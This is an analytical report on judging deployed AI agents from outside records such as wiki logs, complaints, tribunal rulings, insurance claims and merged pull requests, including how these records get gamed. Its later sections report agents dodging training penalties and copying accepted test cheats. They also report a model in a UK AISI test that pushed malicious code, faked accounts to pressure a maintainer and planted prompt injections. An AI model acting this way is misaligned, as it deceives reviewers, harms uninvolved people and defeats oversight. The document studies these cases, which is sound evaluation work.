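The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, went through its own records after reading reports of this kind, and published its findings on 5 October 2026. Muncaster (2026), in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*, summarises them:

- OpenAI agents had made test edits in areas of the wikis that readers don't see, and had changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently in order to misuse it.
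- They had tried and failed to misuse a note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts.
- They had made millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of data queries, which may have contributed to a partial outage of one service in May.

The Foundation found no sign that the agents had compromised its data or used its sites to coordinate. It published a list of the edits, so outsiders can examine them.

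Wikipedia allows bots that disclose themselves and get approval from community editors, but the OpenAI agents had done neither, as Greig (2026) points out in *Wikimedia Foundation*. TomWikiAssist also broke the approval rule, but it wrote articles that patrollers were bound to read, admitted what it was, and was blocked within days. The OpenAI agents edited where hardly anyone looks, and their edits became public only after a special investigation. Someone comparing the two cases by their blocks could easily conclude that TomWikiAssist was the more serious one.

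Much of what the Foundation found would be missing from even a complete edit history, because reading a page or querying a database doesn't create an edit. The evidence is in server logs that outsiders can't see. The Foundation's technology chief, Selena Deckelmann, expressed concern about how much effort the investigation and attribution had taken. A smaller website may not have the staff for such a search, so it could report no agent misbehaviour only because nobody has looked.

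### Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social network X, depends much less on a single moderator noticing something. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate how helpful each note is. In July 2025, X began a pilot that let AI systems write notes too. People still rated the notes, and X applied the same published rule to notes written by AI systems and by people.

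At the core of the rule is a model that predicts the rating that contributor $u$ gives to note $n$:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and $i_u$ measures how generously the contributor rates notes. The product $f_u f_n$ measures agreement between the contributor's viewpoint and the note's. The term $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness after accounting for the other terms. Under the basic rule, X shows a note only if $i_n$ is high enough.

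Suppose $\mu = 0.3$, the raters are equally generous ($i_u = 0$), and their viewpoints are either $+1$ or $-1$. A partisan note with $i_n = 0.1$ and $f_n = 0.4$ gets 0.8 from its own side and 0 from the other. If nine of its ten raters are on its side, its average is 0.72. A neutral note with $i_n = 0.4$ and $f_n = 0$ gets 0.7 from everyone. A simple average would put the partisan note slightly ahead, but the rule strongly favours the neutral one.

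X's note records avoid several of the problems with wiki records. AI writers enrol with X, so attribution is more reliable, and the scoring model adjusts for strict and lenient raters. However, X marks AI-written notes, so raters' attitudes to AI could still affect the scores. Agreement between raters who usually disagree also doesn't prove that a note is accurate, since both sides can be wrong.

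A note needs enough ratings before X can judge it, and a note on an obscure post may never get them. An analyst should count such notes as undecided, because treating them as failures would penalise an AI system for writing about posts that few people saw.

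## Customer disputes, complaints and insurance claims

Notes on X are public, so an analyst can at least count the ones nobody rated. A customer-service agent works mostly in private conversations, and outsiders usually learn of its mistakes only if a customer complains, disputes a charge or goes to a tribunal. The number of complaints therefore depends on what customers do as well as on how often the agent is wrong.

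### The complaint funnel

Suppose an agent wrongly tells a traveller that they can claim a discount after their trip. Before this mistake can appear in a record of upheld complaints, the traveller has to discover it, blame the company or its agent, and take the trouble to complain. Someone then has to decide that the complaint is justified. Cases drop out at every step, as in these invented figures for two agents:

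| Stage | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| The agent makes an error | 300 | 200 |
| The customer notices (half) | 150 | 100 |
| The customer blames the company and complains | 30 (a fifth) | 60 (60%) |
| Someone upholds the complaint (60%) | 18 | 36 |

In the record, the first agent appears to fail in 0.18% of conversations, but the true figure is 3%. The second agent makes a third fewer errors, yet it looks twice as bad because its company put a complaint button in the chat window, which led to twice as many upheld complaints.

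If $e$ is the error rate, $n$ the share of errors that customers notice, $c$ the share of those that lead to a complaint, and $u$ the share of complaints upheld, the recorded rate is

$$R = e\,n\,c\,u.$$

An error reaches the record with probability $g = ncu$, which is 6% for the first agent and 18% for the second. Dividing $R$ by $g$ would recover $e$, but a count of complaints gives only $R$.

Customers are also more likely to notice some kinds of error than others. A customer who is given the wrong opening hours will find out when they arrive and the business is closed, but one who is wrongly told that they don't qualify for a refund may believe it. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* describes how, in April 2025, an AI support bot at the coding company Cursor told a developer about a new policy, which didn't exist, limiting each subscription to one device. A customer who believed the bot might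 have complained about the policy, and whoever sorted the complaints would have had no reason to file that one under wrong information.

The funnel also leaves out complaints about conversations in which the agent was right. If 1% of the customers in the first agent's 9,700 correct conversations complain, perhaps because it properly refused them a refund, they will make 97 complaints, over three times as many as the 30 about real errors. If the company upholds a tenth of those 97 to placate the customers, about 10 of its 28 upheld complaints will be about conversations in which the agent made no error.

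### What each source records

| Source | How a case gets in | What it can establish | How to tell whether an AI agent was involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card chargebacks | A cardholder asks their bank to reverse a charge | That the customer disputed a payment, and who kept the money | Match the charge to the company's chat logs |
| Public complaint databases | A customer writes to a regulator | What the customer alleges and how the company responded | Read the customer's account, if it is public |
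| Tribunal rulings | A customer brings a case and the two sides don't settle | What an adjudicator concluded from both sides' evidence | Read the reasons for the decision |
| Insurance claims | Someone asks an insurer to pay for a loss | That someone claimed, and what the insurer paid | Identify the product, which is easy for a driverless car |

Banks file chargebacks under standard reasons, such as goods that never arrived or a refund the seller promised but didn't pay. If an agent promises a refund by mistake, the dispute can be filed under the same reason as one over an employee's promise. A merchant may decide that a small dispute isn't worth contesting, so a customer can win without having been right. Outsiders seldom see individual chargebacks because banks, merchants and card networks hold the records.

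The best-known public complaint database belongs to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which takes complaints about banks, lenders and other financial companies. A copy hosted by the analytics company Mode has 18 fields, including the product, the issue, the company and its response, but none records whether an AI agent was involved.

Some customers agree to publish their account of what happened, and CFPB's *Release notes* describe a tool for searching these accounts for a word or phrase. An analyst could search for "chatbot", but would find only accounts from customers who knew they were dealing with one and thought it worth mentioning. The search would also return accounts from people whose complaint was that they couldn't get past the chatbot to reach a person.

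The database doesn't show which complaints were justified, either. The bureau forwards each complaint to the company, which typically decides what to do about it (CFPB, 2015). The company then chooses a description of the outcome from a list, such as "Closed with non-monetary relief". Customers could record that they disputed the response until the bureau dropped that option in April 2017, according to Cybersyn's *Financial CFPB Complaint*.

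The CFPB's *Consumer Complaint Database* leaves out complaints that the bureau refers to other regulators, such as those about banks with less than $10 billion in assets, so a small bank could run a very poor AI agent and have no entries. For companies that do appear, the CFPB has advised readers to take account of size or market share. That is sensible, but a bank's size does not show how many of its customers dealt with an AI agent.

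### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A tribunal ruling gives much firmer evidence about a single error. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that travellers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Air Canada refused a refund, and Moffatt went to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, with 650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

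Moffatt had to prove that the chatbot's answer was wrong, that Air Canada had been careless, and that reasonably relying on the answer had cost Moffatt money. A traveller who got the same answer but would have paid full fare anyway would have had no case. Moffatt had also kept a screenshot, while Air Canada failed to file the contract terms it was relying on. The outcome of such a case therefore depends partly on how well each side prepares.

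The ruling doesn't show whether Air Canada's chatbot used a language model or a fixed script, because the airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot. The tribunal didn't need to know, since it held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page. This rule is good for customers, but it gives tribunals little reason to record the details an evaluator would want.

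Rulings are also slow. This one came 15 months after the conversation and a year after an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative also told Moffatt that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The case proves that the error happened but not how common it was, because nobody outside the company knows how many other travellers received the same answer.

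### Insurance claims against driverless cars

The most developed use of insurance claims to evaluate an AI system is for driverless cars. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities, and people can claim against its liability insurance if a crash with one injures them or damages their property. In December 2024, Waymo (2024) published a study, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, that compared these claims with claims against human drivers.

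Exposure, the number of opportunities for something to go wrong, was measured in miles driven. Waymo's cars had covered 25.3 million driverless miles in four cities by the end of July 2024, and NBC Bay Area reports that they had drawn nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, or 0.36 and 0.08 claims per million miles. Swiss Re's data provided two human baselines, one for drivers in general and one for cars built from 2018 to 2021, many of which can brake automatically in an emergency. Even compared with the newer cars, Waymo had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims per mile.

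Two injury claims are too few to estimate the reduction precisely. The 90% figure implies that people driving newer cars would have had about 20 claims over the same distance. Chance could plausibly produce 2 claims if the long-run average were as high as 7, but 7 is still 65% fewer than 20, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole reduction.

Claims per mile work well here. Every mile gives a human or automated driver another opportunity to crash. People usually notice a dented car and want money to repair it. Insurers already collect claims and mileage for human drivers to set prices. Most importantly, crashes lead to claims in a similar way for both groups. If the same share $g$ of crashes leads to a claim in each group, $g$ cancels when you divide one claim rate by the other.

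Crashes with a Waymo and crashes with a human driver may not lead to claims at the same rate. Two drivers can settle a scratch in cash, which is hard to do with a driverless taxi, while the taxi's cameras may discourage doubtful claims. But even if a crash with a Waymo were only half as likely to lead to a claim, the true reduction in injuries would be 80% instead of 90%, which is still large. The two service agents were much easier to rank wrongly because their true error rates differed by only a third.

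Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance, called claims "not a perfect metric", since insurers pay some claims for reasons other than responsibility. The study is also not an independent assessment, because Waymo took part in it and supplied the mileage.

### Checking the result with crash reports

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, has since made its own comparison using crash reports instead of claims. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started from the reports that companies must file with the federal road-safety regulator. Lin and colleagues warn about this kind of compliance data. Some reports are incomplete or unverified, several can describe the same crash, and companies don't have to report how far their cars drove.

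IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how much work it took to make the reports usable:

1. The researchers removed hundreds of redundant records.
2. They dropped incidents in which, for example, the automation was off or no real crash took place. This removed about a quarter of the reported crashes and left 736.
3. They read the descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, because the human figures came from police records. Only 22% qualified.
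4. They calculated rates for Waymo alone, since no other company disclosed its driverless mileage. This left out 50 qualifying crashes involving Cruise's cars and 10 involving Zoox's.

Waymo's cars had 64 qualifying crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places and years. Skipping the third step would have meant comparing every scrape the companies had to report with only the more serious crashes of human drivers. Around half of all crashes are not reported to the police. If many of human drivers' unreported crashes would have qualified under the criteria used for Waymo, the 68% is an underestimate.

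The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, so even a mile is a crude unit of comparison. The mix of cities affects a company's average just as the mix of tasks affects an agent's merge rate.

Crash reports also include collisions for which Waymo is not liable. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, and the driver behind is usually liable. This probably explains part of the difference between the 68% reduction in crashes and the larger reduction in liability claims.

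The IIHS study is a useful check because people outside Waymo classified the crashes, although they still relied on Waymo's mileage. Lin and colleagues use Waymo's earlier studies to illustrate a tension between access and independence, since the organisation with the best data also has the most interest in the result. They recommend being open about methods and having outsiders replicate the work where possible. Relying on Waymo's mileage matters little here, because if Waymo had overstated its miles by 10%, the reduction would fall only from 68% to about 65%.

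Waymo has since published crash figures for over 270 million miles up to June 2026, more than ten times the distance in the claims study. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries. The longer distance matters most for the second figure, because serious-injury crashes are rare. Waymo says its cars avoided 55 of them, which implies that human drivers would have had only about 58 over that distance.

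Insurers want more information before they charge less to cover automated driving. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, a trade association of US insurers, wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses and on repair costs. Driverless cars carry expensive sensors, which can make crashes more expensive. If a car crashed 80% less often but each crash cost five times as much, its insurer would save nothing. Likewise, a service agent that rarely makes mistakes may not save money if those mistakes are costly.

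### What could replace miles for a service agent

The obvious unit for a service agent is the conversation, but it can reward an agent for being slow. Suppose two agents each deal with 1,000 customers' problems:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Conversations | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Upheld complaints | 4 | 6 |
| Complaints per 1,000 conversations | 4 | 2 |
| Complaints per 1,000 problems | 4 | 6 |

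Agent B causes more complaints than Agent A, but its complaint rate per conversation is half as high because it needs three conversations to settle each problem. Dividing complaints by the number of problems is better, provided that someone can link the conversations about the same problem. For an agent that issues refunds, it may be better still to divide by the number of refund decisions or the amount of money involved.

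The analyst would also have to separate types of request, because a question about opening hours offers fewer chances for harm than a disputed bill. Handovers also affect the comparison, because an agent that passes every difficult case to a colleague keeps only the easier ones. The IIHS researchers had a similar problem with Waymo's cars, because a person was supervising in 25 of the 89 qualifying crashes. They left these crashes out of the rate and counted only driverless miles. An evaluator of service agents could likewise report cases that the agent settled alone separately from those it handed over.

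The closest baseline to Swiss Re's human drivers would be the company's own staff, handling the same types of request with the same complaint route. Problems with the agent and with staff would then become recorded complaints in more similar ways, though customers might be quicker to blame a machine than a person.

Usually only the company has these numbers. Lin and colleagues point out that exposure may be impossible to reconstruct later if nobody records it from the start. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes a standard record for every routine interaction between an AI system and a professional in a regulated field such as medicine or finance. Its eight fields include the task, the system's conclusion, the potential harm if that conclusion is wrong, and whether the professional overrode it. A language model would fill in most of the fields and score how well the output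 fits policy and evidence. Tempest-Walters has yet to test how reliable those scores are at scale. But if the record were adapted to customer service, even a simple count of interactions by task and potential harm would provide the denominator that complaint records lack.

### Reports that give a warning but not a rate

Complaints can reveal a problem even without a denominator. Medicine has long used reports this way. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), for example, lets patients and doctors report health problems that follow a vaccination. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) uses VAERS as a model for collecting reports about AI systems. Such solicited reports aren't third-party records, but they have the same statistical limits as complaints.

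A single VAERS report does not show that a vaccine caused an illness, because the illness might have occurred anyway. Officials look for conditions reported unusually often after a particular vaccine, and then investigate. Healthcare providers first noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the increased risk was concentrated in younger men.

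The same comparison works for complaints. Suppose 8% of the complaints about a retailer's agent mention warranties, compared with 2% of the complaints about its human staff. The difference is a good reason to read the agent's conversations about warranties. It doesn't show how many of those conversations went wrong, because 40 complaints could come from 100 errors or from 4,000. The agent's share may even be higher just because the company sends its warranty questions to the agent.

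Such a pattern can be missed if no one analyses the complaints together. Dai and colleagues observe that the CFPB passes complaints to companies to resolve one at a time, and they know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from analysing its database as a whole. Academics who pooled the same complaints, however, found worrying trends.

Informal reports can be enough for a decision. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of the chatbot flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. The posts couldn't show what share of conversations was affected, but OpenAI didn't need a precise figure to make that decision. Dai and colleagues add that examples of this fault were unusually easy to share, because it affected all sorts of users and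 made for funny or alarming posts. A fault that harmed only a few people, in less striking ways, might have gone unnoticed.

Ranking two agents is harder, because people differ in how readily they report. One approach that Dai and colleagues describe is to assume a limit on how much reporting rates can vary. In the notation of the funnel, if an error by one agent is at most $K$ times as likely to reach the record as an error by the other, then

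$$\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{R_2}{R_1} \;\le\; \frac{e_2}{e_1} \;\le\; K\cdot\frac{R_2}{R_1}.$$

The second agent had twice as many upheld complaints as the first. If one agent's errors could be up to three times as likely as the other's to reach the record ($K = 3$), the second agent's true error rate could be anywhere from two thirds of the first's to six times it, so the complaints can't settle which agent is better. An analyst who assumed that $K$ was no more than 1.5 would conclude that the second agent was worse. That conclusion would be wrong in this example, because the second agent's errors were three times as likely to reach the record. The analyst therefore needs evidence for the limit, such as an audit sample of each agent's conversations.

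## How agents, operators and vendors can game the records

Gaming a record means improving the recorded outcome without improving the work it is meant to measure. For example, a company could remove the complaint button from its agent's chat window. It would then receive fewer complaints, even though the agent would make just as many errors. People have more reason to game a record once sales or training rewards depend on it.

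### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers use them to control something. The idea is now best known in a general form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." An agent's merge rate, for example, may track the quality of its work only until vendors advertise the rate or developers train agents to raise it.

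How badly a measure fails depends on the gap between it and the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when pushing the measure higher does nothing for the goal, and strong when it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the gap. If both are normally distributed, an agent that scores $m$ points above average on the record will on average be

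$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

points above average in quality. Here $a$ is the variance of quality among agents and $b$ the variance of the gap. The covariance $c$ is negative if worse agents tend to have larger gaps. Three invented cases show how much this matters:

| Situation | Standard deviation of quality | Standard deviation of the gap | Correlation between them | Average quality of an agent that scores 10 points above average |
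|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody aims at the record | 10 | 5 | 0 | 8 points above average |
| Vendors of good and bad agents game it alike | 10 | 20 | 0 | 2 points above average |
| Mostly vendors of bad agents game it | 10 | 20 | −0.75 | 2.5 points below average |

In the last case, a customer who chose the agent with the best record would do worse than one who chose at random. This can happen only if the gap varies more than quality does. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the gap varies less than quality, and show that selecting for higher scores then still improves the goal, an outcome they call benign. In their example of the strong law, the gap has a heavy tail, so extreme values are fairly common. The very highest scores then come almost entirely from the gap, and the goal falls towards its minimum.

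### What a vendor's merge rate leaves out

Cognition, which makes Devin, reports in *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* that "67% of its PRs are now merged vs 34% last year". It doesn't give the number of PRs behind either figure or explain how it counted open ones. It also leaves out the mix of tasks, who merged the PRs, and how the code fared after merging.

Cognition recommends Devin for clearly specified tasks that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours, so Devin's merge rate may have risen partly because customers learned to choose such tasks. Devin also made about a third of the commits to Cognition's own web app. If the 67% includes that work, Cognition's staff decided some of the merges. Cognition attributes part of the increase to Devin's better understanding of large codebases, which may well be right, but outsiders can't recount merges in customers' private code.

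Evaluators can recount public pull requests (PRs). Amplifying found 83,590 public Devin PRs from 24 August to 18 October 2026, and projects had merged 70.4% of them. That is close to Cognition's figure, but 86.9% of the merged PRs had no review record, even from a bot. If that share applies to the whole period, about 9 in 100 Devin PRs were merged after a recorded review. People may have read some of the other merged PRs without leaving a record. In smaller samples, the median time to merge was 23 minutes, and a person other than the author had reviewed 18.3% of merged PRs. That share was 51.6% in repositories that belonged to a company or had at least 10 stars.

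The rate can also change quickly. Amplifying had put it at 60.3% for the eight weeks to 16 August, so Cognition could truthfully have advertised a 10-point improvement in about two months. Less review doesn't explain the increase, because the share of merges without a review record fell over the same period. But the latest 12,600 or so PRs came from 1,220 people, down from 1,756, so some of the improvement may reflect who was using Devin.

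A vendor can also choose the denominator of its success rate. Suppose an agent receives 100 tasks and gives up on 20 without opening a PR. It opens 120 PRs for the other 80 tasks. Projects merge 60 of these PRs, reject 40 and leave 20 open. The merged PRs cover 56 different tasks.

| What the vendor counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Merged PRs out of all PRs | 60 of 120 (50%) |
| Tasks with a merged PR out of all tasks | 56 of 100 (56%) |
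| Merged PRs out of decided PRs | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Tasks with a merged PR out of tasks with any PR | 56 of 80 (70%) |

Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* counts the work in a session if anyone merged at least one of its pull requests. Among sessions without a pull request, it discards the unproductive ones, such as those in which Devin lacked the access it needed. These rules are sensible for adding up useful work, and Cognition considers the first one conservative, since a session can be useful even if every pull request is rejected. But a success rate calculated with the same rules would leave out many of the failures.

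Splitting changes into several PRs can also raise the merge rate. If an agent puts nine trivial edits and one faulty redesign into a single PR and a maintainer rejects it, the merge rate is 0%. If the agent submits the same work as ten PRs, the rate could be 90%. But small PRs are also easier to review, so splitting isn't evidence of bad intent. None of the studies described so far found a vendor splitting work or submitting only easy tasks to improve a published rate, though Cognition did publish a rate without its denominator.

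### Agents that learn to get work accepted

Some developers train agents on how people respond to the agents' work. Cursor deploys a version of its coding agent, Composer, and turns users' responses into rewards for further training, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. daily.dev's summary of the post, which has the same title, reports that Cursor can release a new version every five hours. Users kept the agent's edits slightly more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

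But the agent also learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. It sometimes sent broken commands to its tools, which spared it a negative reward. It also began asking unnecessary questions instead of making risky edits. AI Beat's *The agent learns to dodge* (2026) explains that the agent couldn't be penalised for code it never wrote. Cursor noticed both behaviours through monitoring and changed the rewards.

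The second habit would raise scores on many outcome measures. Suppose an agent makes 100 edits and users keep 80. It then learns to ask a question instead of making the 25 riskiest edits, 15 of which users would have undone. Users now keep 70 of 75 edits, so the acceptance rate rises from 80% to 93%, even though users get 10 fewer useful edits. Cursor's developer collects the data itself, so they aren't third-party records, but a developer could reward an agent for merges in the same way.

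An agent can also pressure the reviewer. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt caused no real-world harm, but it went far beyond TomWikiAssist's public protest about an editor.

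This case shows that a model can invent supporters for its own PR, although the model did so to complete the challenge, not to game an evaluation record by raising a merge rate. If the invented accounts comment on the PR, an analyst who keeps only PRs with outside comments, as Pinna and colleagues did, will mistake them for independent reviewers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI found the problem when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems.

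Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of the model's 43 runs included unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. The most severe case involved fake accounts. The test conditions were too permissive to show how common such behaviour is in ordinary use.

Asking a model whether it would do such a thing is a poor safeguard. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information to the model's working notes to indicate that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with all 16, the model continued the attack in every sample, although it usually acknowledged the harm when asked separately. Five other models often showed the same inconsistency.

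### How one accepted cheat can spread

Agents can also learn from what a system has accepted from others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to fit the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

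Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could open a file that listed their teammates' code and labelled each submission accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

One of the experiments comes close to directly testing Goodhart's law. Vaid told some agents working alone that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of the 68 agents told this, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that were not told this and had no teammates' work to copy.

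Most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and other models could behave very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted.

These results come from experiments rather than platform records. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a test that honest work would fail. Agents on real projects also read code that maintainers have already merged, so a cheat could spread there in the same way, but we can't tell from the experiments how often this happens.

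### When the reviewers change

Figures drawn from records can change over time even if nobody games them. OpenClaw, the software that ran TomWikiAssist, received about two PRs a week in December 2025 and 3,400 a week by February 2026. *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw* (Bathija, 2026) found that the share of PRs merged fell from about 48% to under 9.3%. Bathija works for Greptile, which sells AI code review and reviews OpenClaw's PRs, so the company benefits if readers find the problem alarming. The 48% figure is also based on very few PRs.

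Some of the fall in merge rate was unrelated to code quality. More than ten people independently tried to add the same search feature. If ten agents each submit a perfect version and the project needs only one, their merge rate is 10%. Other submissions received little care. One contributor opened 106 PRs in a day, with a median gap of three seconds.

Such a flood of PRs can reduce scrutiny as well as the acceptance rate. At 9% acceptance, 3,400 PRs a week still produce about 300 merges, up from about one. Even if the maintainers became stricter about which PRs they considered, they may have had much less time to check each one they merged.

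AI reviewers can help with the volume, but they can also inflate an agent's merge rate. Cognition, for instance, also offers Devin for first-pass reviews, so the same product could write a PR and review it, though Cognition says human review is still necessary. Suppose 80% of an agent's PRs are good, and human reviewers accept 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad. The merge rate is 76%. An AI reviewer built on the same model might miss the same faults and accept 60% of the bad PRs, which would raise the merge rate to 84% with no change in the quality of the PRs.

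This is possible but has not been shown. In Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer that used the same model as the agents approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But those cheats were probably easy to recognise in the code. Mistakes might be harder to recognise if the reviewer and the agents misunderstand what a project needs in the same way. AI reviewers also read text that the submitter controls, which could contain instructions meant to manipulate them (prompt injection). In the AISI incident, the model tried to plant such instructions to make other AI coding assistants act against their users' intentions.

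### Defences and their costs

Evaluators can wait for later outcomes, because code that a reviewer approved can still fail in use. But if a developer releases new versions of an agent within hours, results from a 30-day wait may describe a version that nobody uses any more. Vendors can also game later outcomes, for example by having staff repair the agent's faults from accounts that the analyst doesn't connect with the vendor.

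Using several records with different keepers makes it harder for one trick to work on all of them. In the second case in the first table, averaging four equally good records with unrelated gaps would halve the standard deviation of the gap, from 20 to 10. An agent that scored 10 points above average would then be 5 points better than average instead of 2. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining measures but leave the method to future work. Linking the records also takes effort, and the benefit shrinks if all the keepers rely on the same AI reviewer.

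Vendors can't target an outcome so easily if they don't know which one counts. Vaid recommends a similar precaution within agent teams, with a system labeling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. But secrecy prevents vendors and readers from checking the evaluator's work, and it ends once the results are published. An evaluator could instead publish a list of possible measures in advance and choose among them at random after the evaluation period ends.

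Random audits need someone skilled to examine each case, but even a small audit can expose repeated gaming. If an evaluator audits 5% of PRs at random, a single fake has a 5% chance of being selected. If someone submits 50 fakes, the chance that the audit includes at least one is $1 - 0.95^{50} = 92\%$. The auditor must still recognise it, and discovery doesn't undo all the damage. When Vaid added a line to the shared file saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, the share of agents that copied it fell from 96% to 68%. Rejecting cheats at the start wasn't enough either, since 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that the AI reviewer had almost always rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system accepted a cheat than afterwards.

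Excluding self-merged work takes little effort, but it can remove most of the data, as it would for the merged Codex fixes in *Merged, Not Measured*. The analyst should also exclude PRs that users closed themselves, since removing only the self-merged ones would make the agent look worse. The rule is easy to evade by merging from a second account or asking a colleague to merge, so it works best alongside a check of who the reviewers are.

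### Is benchmark gaming easier to detect?

Agents game benchmarks and other constructed tasks too. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the grading) during training on such tasks. In one type of task, the agent had to rebuild a deleted feature, and tests checked the result. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that redefined the symbols in a mathematical statement so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The automatic checker accepted the proof, and the platform added it to a shared library, where other agents found it. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

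Cheating is usually easier to prove in a benchmark than in a merged PR because the evaluator controls the task. Vaid's problems came from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark designed so that correct code fails. A passing result was therefore a strong sign of cheating, which readers could confirm from the code. An evaluator can also change the tests and run the agent again. A merged PR often has no agreed right answer, and the maintainer can't review it again without remembering the first review.

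A vendor's selective reporting can be easier to detect in public records than in private benchmark runs. If a vendor runs a benchmark privately ten times and publishes only the best score, outsiders may never learn of the other nine. But anyone can count an agent's public merges and look for signs of review, as Amplifying did for Devin.

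## How records compare with curated benchmarks

Some curated benchmarks for coding agents, such as SWE-bench, consist of third-party records. Several of SWE-bench's faults come from reusing issues and tests that people wrote to improve their own projects.

### How a merged pull request becomes a test question

The makers of SWE-bench collected resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects, along with the PR that resolved each one. An agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and then edits the code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that two sets of tests score the result:

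1. Tests that fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. These check whether the agent resolved the issue.
2. Tests that pass both before and after the original fix. These check whether the agent broke something else.

The agent must pass both sets of tests without seeing them. A PR can become a task only if some of its tests fail without the fix, which rules out many merged changes. *Merged, Not Measured* found that of 28 merged performance fixes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the unfixed code.

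Even a test that detects the fix can be unfair to an agent. One issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, was about a function that ignored its `copy` setting. While discussing the pull request, the project's developers decided to warn users that a later version would remove the setting, and the pull request's test checks the exact wording of that warning. The test was fair to people who had followed the discussion, but an agent that reads only the issue has almost no chance of passing.

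OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for faults. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, mostly because their tests might fail valid solutions. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. With the best available software for running it, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original set. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the screening had evidently removed faulty tasks and not just hard ones.

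### Faults that survived the screening

In February 2026, OpenAI published another audit, this time of 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions:

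- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions, so a correct solution with a different name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered something outside the description. One PR had fixed three issues at once. The task describes one of them, but the tests check all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

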